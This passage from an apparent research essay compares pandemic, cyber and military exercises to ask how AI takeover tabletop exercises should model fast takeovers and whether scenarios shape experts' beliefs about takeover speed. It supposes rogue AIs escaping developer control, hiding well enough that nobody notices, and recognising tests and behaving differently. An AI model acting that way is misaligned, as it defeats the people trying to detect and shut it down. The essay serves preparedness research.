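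The US Department of Health and Human Services tried a different approach in Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that ran from January to August 2019. The main exercise, in August, involved federal agencies, 12 states, and many hospitals and local health departments. Play began about seven weeks after the first American case of a new influenza, when the virus was already spreading widely. Planners wrote a forecast of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the US into the scenario, so these numbers don't measure how well the players did.

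The players' difficulties were more informative. Players were unsure which agency was in charge, and they found that the country couldn't make enough medical supplies. Both problems appeared again when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The exercise had the wrong virus and fewer deaths than the million-plus Americans who eventually died of Covid, but it identified real weaknesses in the response. An AI exercise could likewise teach officials about their own institutions even if it got the AI's behaviour wrong.

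*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises using RAND's more recent Viral Uplift scenario, with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, causing a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

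Participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI made biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or changed the threat completely. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These couldn't prevent the pandemic in the story, which had already begun, but starting after prevention had failed led participants to ask for measures that would give people more time in future.

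Pandemic exercises can include terrible defeats partly because a pandemic leaves most people alive, so players can still save lives after a million deaths. An AI takeover may not allow this kind of partial success. Once the AI's control is irreversible, players can't reduce the damage by regaining some control, though they might still be able to negotiate.

### Whether Dark Winter was too fast

The main criticism of Dark Winter was that its simulated smallpox spread unrealistically fast. According to Scientific American, the exercise assumed that, for several generations of the disease, each infected person would infect ten others. Many scientists considered this too extreme because epidemiologists hadn't observed such rapid spread in real outbreaks.

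The assumption makes an enormous difference, as we can see by starting with 3,000 infections and comparing it with a rate of three:

| Generation | Infections if each person infects ten | Infections if each person infects three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

If each generation takes two weeks, the faster outbreak grows a thousandfold in six weeks. The slower one takes almost 13 weeks, which would give a government about twice as long to make and distribute vaccine.

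Randy Larsen, who helped design the exercise, says in an interview in Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter* that the assumed rate was three and that this wasn't too high. His memory is probably wrong. Three of his fellow designers defended a rate of ten in a 2002 article. They had studied past outbreaks in Europe and thought a lower rate would be unreasonably optimistic for a winter attack on a population with little immunity. The projection of three million infections also fits a rate of ten.

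One of the most important of those outbreaks was in Yugoslavia in 1972. The anthropologist Barrett argues that Dark Winter took its key assumptions from this epidemic but largely ignored why it was so severe. Kosovan Albanians were socially marginalised and had relatively poor public health services, so a transmission rate from that outbreak might not apply to Oklahoma City. Yugoslavia also contained the outbreak after 175 cases by vaccinating about 18 million people, so a fast start didn't make defeat inevitable.

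Larsen also argues that the rate was irrelevant, because the purpose was to find out whether the United States was prepared. This is partly right. To stop an outbreak, people have to prevent a share of infections equal to

1 − 1/*R*

where *R* is the number of people each case would otherwise infect. That share is 90 percent if *R* is ten and 67 percent if *R* is three. With 12 million doses, the government couldn't have vaccinated two-thirds of the population, let alone nine-tenths. It was unprepared for mass vaccination either way.

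But the rate matters for choosing a policy. At a rate of three, officials might stop the outbreak by finding patients' contacts and vaccinating them. At ten, they would have much less room for mistakes and more reason to vaccinate everyone. The exercise also influenced people who hadn't taken part. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, referred to it several times. Someone who hears only the figure of a million deaths can't tell how much it depends on one assumption.

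Dark Winter shows that exercises aren't always biased toward slow, winnable crises. Its designers wanted to test whether leaders were ready for a severe attack, so they had little reason to make the disease easy to contain. Planners training a local fire service have the opposite incentive, because firefighters learn more from a fire they can fight. An exercise's purpose may therefore affect its pace more than the need to keep players busy does.

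### Power cuts and break-ins

Cyber defence exercises treat time very differently from one another. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation holds GridEx every two years. Thousands of people at power companies and government agencies practise their response and recovery plans from their own workplaces during simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. Senior executives and officials discuss the policy questions in a separate tabletop exercise.

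GridEx's planners deliberately make the attacks severe enough to overwhelm even well-prepared organisations, which is the opposite of FEMA's advice about local responders. The defenders lose the opening stage, and the exercise is about recovery. Players still have to decide which customers should get power first, how to share spare equipment and what to tell the public.

Locked Shields is an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. National teams spend two days defending the computer systems of a fictional country while a red team attacks them in real time. The defenders also have to answer legal questions and deal with the media. The computers are virtual, so a successful attack doesn't harm anyone.

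To fit a campaign into two days, the organisers give the attackers details of the defenders' systems that a real intruder might need months to find. They also plan the attacks so that every team faces roughly the same ones, which makes the scores comparable. In early editions, a team that lost a computer could have it restored for a points penalty and keep practising.

Like other red-team exercises, Locked Shields is better evidence of the defenders' speed than of the attackers'. The defenders expect an attack and have nothing else to do, so they probably work at close to their top speed.

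In other tests, an organisation assumes that a breach has already happened and gives testers the access an intruder might have gained, such as an ordinary employee's account. It then measures how long its staff take to notice and remove them. This doesn't show whether the outer defences work, but the organisation doesn't need a plausible story about how they failed.

The most realistic tests are unannounced. In 2023, CISA testers broke into the network of a US federal agency whose defenders didn't know about the test. The defenders didn't notice for about five months. The intrusion was slow, but during those months they had no more warning than a fast one would have given them. Several published AI takeover scenarios also combine long preparation with little warning, and CISA's test shows that this can happen outside fiction and without superhuman skill.

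### Bringing a sunken fleet back

Military planners had to deal with an early defeat in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that involved about 13,500 people and cost roughly $250 million. Retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, who commanded the opposing force of a simulated Persian Gulf country, attacked first and sank 16 American ships in the simulation.

The organisers restored the ships and continued. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision. If someone killed him on the first day, he said, he could either do nothing for the next 13 days or come back to life and get 13 more days of use out of the exercise. Thousands of troops were taking part, and the organisers had more to test than the fleet's defence.

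The main problem came after the reset, when the organisers restricted what Van Riper's forces could do and he gave up his command in protest. The official report later acknowledged that the organisers had eventually scripted the ending to ensure an American victory. An exercise can still be useful after a reset, but commanders can't use a scripted victory to find out whether their plans would work against an enemy who is free to respond.

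Van Riper's victory wasn't a perfect test either. Some officials argued that the exercise had placed the ships closer to shore than they would have been in a real war. But an early defeat may be an exercise's most important result, so the sensible response would have been to record the loss rather than treat it as an interruption, investigate whether the simulation had caused it, and run the opening again.

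AI exercises could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the player in charge of the AI wins ten minutes into a four-hour game. The facilitator might rule that the AI's plan failed, to give everyone else something to do. If this happens often, records of completed games will contain few fast takeovers even if players keep finding ways to achieve them. The facilitator could avoid this by recording the AI's ten-minute win as the result and starting a second game.

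### Which methods would work for AI takeover

Exercise designers can therefore include fast or unwinnable events in several ways, each with its own disadvantage:

| Method | Example | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start after the failure | Crimson Contagion, assumed-breach tests | Practising a response when prevention has failed | Players may neglect prevention |
| Compress time | Dark Winter, Clade X | Covering weeks or months in a day or two | Decisions seem quicker than they would be |
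| Allow defeat | Clade X, the opening of GridEx | Finding out what players lack | Players may treat a scripted defeat as a forecast |
| Give no notice | CISA's 2023 test | Measuring how long people take to notice | One organisation may not be typical |
| Work backward to prevention | Some RAND exercises | Preparing for events too fast to stop | The cause is whatever the designers invented |

The biggest obstacle to using these methods for AI takeover is the lack of past cases. Dark Winter's critics could compare its transmission rate with those of real outbreaks, and its designers could cite other outbreaks in its defense. Nobody can check the assumed speed of an AI takeover this way. Covid showed which of Crimson Contagion's findings were right, and survivors could use that knowledge to prepare for the next pandemic. After an AI takeover, people might never be able to correct their plans.

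Smaller incidents, such as AI agents escaping from a test or hacking into another company, can help because investigators can record when each one started, when someone noticed and how long staff took to stop it. But these records will leave out incidents where an AI hid well enough that nobody noticed, so the average warning time in known cases could be much too optimistic.

AI exercises also lack some of the standards that evaluators normally judge players against. CISA's evaluators compare what players do with existing plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of losing control of an AI, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An evaluator can't say that officials declared an emergency six hours late if nobody has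 agreed when they should declare one. HSEEP uses workshops to write plans and exercises to test them, so governments may need to hold workshops on losing control of an AI before they run exercises on it.

Starting an exercise after a failure would work well as long as players begin before the point of no return. For example, the exercise could begin with a rogue AI already running on servers outside its developer's control. Players wouldn't have to argue about how it escaped, and they could find out who has authority to disconnect the servers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Designers could run the exercise several times, giving the AI more resources each time, to find out how much it needs before players no longer have a response they think would work.

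An AI company could also run an assumed-breach test on its own systems by giving testers the access that a disloyal AI might have. This would measure detection without anyone having to act out a superintelligence. If the testers used a real AI, though, it might recognise the test and behave differently, which a virus can't do. Somani and colleagues raise this problem for evaluations of AI models in general.

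Compressed time is riskier, because designers might speed up the AI without allowing for the time people need. Suppose officials in a tabletop exercise take 30 minutes to agree on a shutdown that would really take three days of calls, legal advice and negotiation. If the AI needs only a day to spread too far to shut down, the officials will appear to stop it when they would have been two days late. Designers could time those steps separately and add that time to the simulated clock.

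Designers could run exercises about slow, secret takeovers over a longer period. FEMA's course manual describes prevention exercises in which people practise sharing intelligence for up to 30 days, playing for only a limited time each day. An AI exercise could use the same format to hide a few signs of a takeover among a month of ordinary reports. This would test whether participants notice that something is wrong while busy with other work, which a two-hour crisis meeting can't do.

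No-notice drills would be most useful for measuring shutdown times. A government could ask a data centre to isolate a group of servers at three in the morning and time how long it takes. Drills at one site might still give a misleading picture of a worldwide shutdown. If twelve operators all have to act, and each has a 95 percent chance of finishing within an hour, the chance that all twelve will is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. This assumes independent delays, but a shared problem, such as a failed communications network, could delay every operator at once.

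Letting players lose is easy, and it would most directly address the worry that exercises make takeovers too slow. A facilitator could spend ten minutes describing an unstoppable takeover and leave the rest of a two-hour session for discussing what would have prevented it. Players would still have decisions to make, such as which safeguards to fund and which systems AI should never control. The exercise would deliberately give officials no chance to respond, and some might object to that.

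Working backward is therefore the best of these methods for instant takeovers. Emergency planners already take prevention seriously, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2005) gave prevention exercises their own volume, which included a role for red teams. But real root-cause analysis starts with something that happened. In an AI exercise, the designers invent the cause, so players who trace the disaster to a stolen password may simply recommend better passwords. Designers could reduce this problem by giving each group a different cause, without telling it the other groups' causes, and looking for safeguards that several groups independently recommend.

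## Whether scenarios change what experts believe

Experts who spend years on slow takeover stories may come to expect slow takeovers, or may keep the stories separate from their forecasts, as the Sable story's writers did. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how imagining an event affects people's expectations. Most of their participants were students predicting events such as elections and floods, but a few experiments involved professional forecasters and political experts.

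### Events that are easy to picture

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, a habit psychologists call the simulation heuristic. This usually works because common events tend to be easy to imagine, but it fails when something else makes an event easy to imagine, such as a vivid film or, as the AI Futures Project concedes, writing a scenario.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record. Imagining an event can therefore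 change one belief without changing a closely related one. An expert who has pictured a slow takeover might become more confident that people will get a warning, but not change their estimate of how many months it will last.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference to their expectations. If the same is true of AI scenarios, a writer's careful reasoning may affect readers' expectations less than what the scenario leads them to imagine.

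Imagining something can also change what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

Sherman and colleagues tested whether people judge an event less likely when it is hard to imagine. They told students about a disease that was spreading on campus. For some students the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, and for others they were obscure, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms came to think they were less likely to catch the disease.

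An expert who can't picture an AI winning in an hour may take that failure as evidence that it won't happen. This may be the best psychological reason to think that experts underestimate instant takeovers. But gradual loss of control is also hard to picture, so experts could underestimate it for the same reason.

Yudkowsky cites research in which people estimated the number of deaths from different causes. Their errors correlated with the selective coverage in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89. This suggests that people learn about risks from the stories they hear, though newspapers may also choose stories about what their readers already fear.

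### Details that make a story convincing

In one experiment, students read about Linda, who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Yudkowsky reports that 89 percent of them thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

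Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who devised the problem, also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Relations could be suspended without an invasion, so the second group's estimates should have been lower, but they were more than three times as high.

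Tversky and Kahneman found smaller effects on two other questions. The estimates below are geometric means, a kind of average that stops a few high answers from dominating:

| Outcome in 1983 | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
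| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

The added causes were a dramatic rise in oil prices and an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that adding the price rise had a fairly small effect because a large drop in oil consumption already makes people think of one.

If a slow scenario shifted an AI expert's odds by these factors, an expert who had given slow takeovers a 50 percent chance would raise it to between 59 and 77 percent, so a story could plausibly triple someone's odds. But these questions were about rare events that most participants had probably never thought about in detail, and someone who has studied AI takeover for years may move much less.

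Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland might reasonably have judged a diplomatic break more likely after reading about such an invasion. Similarly, a takeover scenario might change an expert's mind by describing a danger the expert had missed.

In another experiment, though, people saw both possibilities together and still made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58 percent chose it. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29 percent made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the added detail convincing, and a good scenario contains many such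 links.

Details can also distort spending. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students about to fly to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance covering the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and only $7.44 for the whole trip. Officials might likewise pay more for a safeguard against one vivid kind of AI takeover than for one that works against many kinds.

People can learn to avoid some of these mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students the correct argument about a dice problem alongside a tempting wrong one, 76 percent chose the correct one. A similar argument was much less effective for the Linda problem. Someone surveying AI experts could at least ask about "a takeover" and "a takeover that starts with a cyberattack" side by side, so the experts can see that the first includes the second.

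### Experts who imagine too many futures

Scenario consultants encourage clients to imagine a wide range of futures so that they don't become too sure of one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent on average.

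The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158 percent, which would have been wrong whatever happened. Canada held together, but in 1995 Quebec voted against independence by only about one percentage point. If a few more people had voted the other way, the experts who had taken a break-up more seriously might have been more accurate.

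Open-minded experts were the most susceptible, especially when the scenarios were about their own specialism. Experts who saw politics through one big theory tended to dismiss strange possibilities, and so made fewer of these errors. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) similarly found that experts with strong theories and a preference for definite explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way. Expertise alone therefore doesn't protect people from being swayed by scenarios, and some of the experts who are swayed least may simply be stubborn.

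An imbalance in the scenarios could turn this general inflation into a bias about speed. Suppose an expert thinks fast and slow takeovers are equally likely, then works through a dozen slow scenarios and no fast ones. If this multiplies the expert's estimate for slow takeovers by 1.58, from 50 to 79 percent, and leaves the estimate for fast ones at 50, rescaling the two to total 100 percent gives slow takeovers 61 percent. If the expert had explored fast takeovers just as thoroughly, both estimates would have risen, and rescaling would have restored the even split. Writing many scenarios, as the AI Futures Project recommends, is therefore a good remedy only if they cover fast and slow takeovers in similar detail.

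Better training may prevent the problem. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training, or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to consider more possible futures, but also warned them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent.

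The forecasters then spent months predicting world events. Mellers and colleagues measured their accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in a forecast, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Scenario training helped slightly overall, but in the last week of a question, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with none.

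The evidence that training reduces overconfidence comes from training in probability. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that an hour of this training halved overconfidence over the following year. The training taught forecasters to ask how often similar things had happened before, which is hard to do for AI takeover. Moore and colleagues also mention a 1965 experiment in which psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they learned more about a patient's life, without becoming correspondingly more accurate. A detailed takeover scenario might affect its readers in the same way.

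### What surveys of AI experts can show

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers to take part in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

In one scenario, a single superintelligent AI quickly took over the world, as in Bostrom's book. Two others matched the two halves of Christiano's essay, and the rest involved war and deliberate misuse. Respondents could also assign probability to unlisted scenarios. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their answers.

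This disagreement is some evidence against the idea that one popular story dominated the field. But the scenarios differed in many ways besides speed, so a respondent who doubted Bostrom's may have doubted the single AI, the quick victory or both. The survey also predates ChatGPT and all the recent detailed scenarios, which makes it more useful as history than as a guide to what researchers think now.

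A question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, who were not necessarily specialists in AI risk, is more directly about takeoff speed. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of machines matching them at every task, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. Many researchers therefore expected a much slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*. This is some evidence against the idea that stories make experts expect slow takeoffs, since some of the people who write the most stories expect faster takeoffs than their colleagues do. However, the story writers and the surveyed researchers differ in many other ways, and many researchers will have changed their minds since 2022.

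In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to divide their probability among written descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, they gave rapid progress 23 percent and slow progress 28 percent. Making the answers add up to 100 percent avoids the problem Tetlock found, but a more vivid description could still attract too much of the total. The question was also about how capable AI would be by 2030, and even knowing that would leave open how quickly it would improve afterward.

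These questions don't cover how long a takeover would last or how much warning people would get. Even if they did, a single round of answers couldn't show where the respondents' beliefs came from.

### Before and after an exercise

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on interviews led by an outside specialist to describe how running Intelligence Rising for almost four years changed the views of its three lead facilitators. The facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

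The game didn't make rapid progress feel normal to them. AI advances quickly in almost every session, yet they still found it hard to accept what continued progress at that pace would mean. When a powerful AI product appeared with little warning, they were emotionally unprepared and had to stop and think before they could adjust their expectations and their work.

These observations are useful, but they come from three people remembering how their beliefs changed. AI also improved a great deal between 2020 and 2024, so they might have changed their minds without playing the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate evaluation of the players, which would be better evidence if it recorded the players' beliefs about speed before and after a game.

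Adler titled his essay about playing the rogue AI *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His thinking could have changed without affecting how fast he expects the risk to arrive. His experience also may not be typical, since players who learned nothing from the simulation probably wouldn't write about it.

No one seems to have published a before-and-after study of *AI 2027*'s readers either. The scenario's large readership doesn't show whether it changed people's beliefs. Some readers probably chose it because they already expected rapid progress, and others may have found it absurd and become more sceptical.

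A note telling readers not to treat a scenario as a forecast may not help much. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city had been negligent before a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood was too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57 percent thought the city had been negligent. When a third group was told to ignore hindsight, 56 percent still blamed the city. Hindsight differs from the pull of a good story, but the result is a reason to test such notes before relying on them.

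### Other reasons for experts' views

The people who attend an exercise may already share its assumptions. Suppose 40 percent of AI researchers expect a slow takeover, but the organisers invite people interested in crisis response, and 70 percent of that group expect one. Even if the exercise changes nobody's mind, 70 percent of players will say in a survey afterwards that they expect a slow takeover.

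Players also influence each other. In the forecasting tournament, people who could see others' predictions were more accurate than people working alone, and people in teams were more accurate still. Other people's views can therefore affect forecasts without any story. When players leave an AI exercise with new beliefs, the cause may be a persuasive colleague rather than the plot.

Professional background seems to matter a great deal. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried ones were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. After weeks of reading and debating each other's arguments, the worried group still gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics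 gave 0.12 percent.

In odds, that gap is a factor of about 200, compared with 3.4 for the strongest effect among the forecasters in Istanbul. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and the institute had deliberately picked people who disagreed. But a few stories would need an extraordinarily large effect to create a gap that wide, and weeks of argument barely narrowed it. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would transform the world.

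Technical evidence can also change experts' minds. The AI Futures Project, for example, changed its forecast of automated coding because of its new model. An expert who reads a new scenario in the same month as a new measurement of AI progress may not know which persuaded them more.

Any of these, or several together, could explain why experts expect fast or slow takeovers. A story might persuade someone to work on AI safety, where colleagues and technical papers then shape what they believe about speed. The story would have affected their beliefs indirectly, and asking them years later wouldn't reveal how much.

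### An experiment that would isolate the story

No published study seems to isolate the effect of narrative on experts' beliefs about takeover speed. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning experts to read a fast takeover scenario, a slow one or a plain list of arguments. Random assignment would leave only chance differences between the groups in background, prior reading and other traits.

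The scenarios should have the same writer, length, technology and ending. If people survived the slow takeover and died in the fast one, readers might be reacting to the ending. A fast scenario also contains reasons to expect a fast takeover, so readers might change their minds because of those reasons and not the story. To separate these effects, half of the readers who get a list should see the reasons behind the fast scenario, and the other half should see the reasons behind the slow one.

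Before reading, all participants would assume that a takeover happens and divide 100 percent probability among several durations, such as less than a week, a week to a year, and more than a year. They would also estimate the chance of getting enough warning to respond and the speed of takeoff, and split a hypothetical $100 million among prevention, detection and emergency response. They would answer the same questions right after reading and again six months later, when the details of the story had faded.

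For each speed, the effect of narrative would be:

average change among story readers − average change among list readers

The pattern across the groups would show what kind of effect it was:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Readers of each story move toward its speed, and further than readers of the matching list | People are learning the speed from the plot |
| Readers of both stories move toward slow takeovers, compared with list readers | Reading any takeover story makes slow ones seem likelier |
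| Story readers and list readers move equally | The reasons matter and the story adds nothing |
| Probabilities stay the same but spending changes | Stories affect plans without changing stated beliefs |

If only the first result appeared, the stories experts read would matter more than the storytelling format, and publishing more fast scenarios might correct the bias. If the second result appeared, the bias would be much harder to correct, because even fast stories would make people expect slower takeovers.

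Finding enough experts would be difficult. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)² people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's changes in belief. If *s* is 20 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 63 people per group, or 252 for all four. The 75 researchers who answered the 2021 survey would be enough to detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Including machine learning researchers and government officials would help, and would also show whether stories affect them differently.

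Many AI experts have already read *AI 2027*, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more scenario on people who know many. Even if that effect were small, the first scenario they read could have had a large one. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by recruiting officials who are about to start working on AI and following them for a year or two.

The same design would work for exercises. Some groups would play a fast crisis, some would play a slow one, and some would discuss the arguments for two hours without any plot. But players in the same group influence one another, so ten groups of twelve would provide much less evidence than 120 people reading alone.
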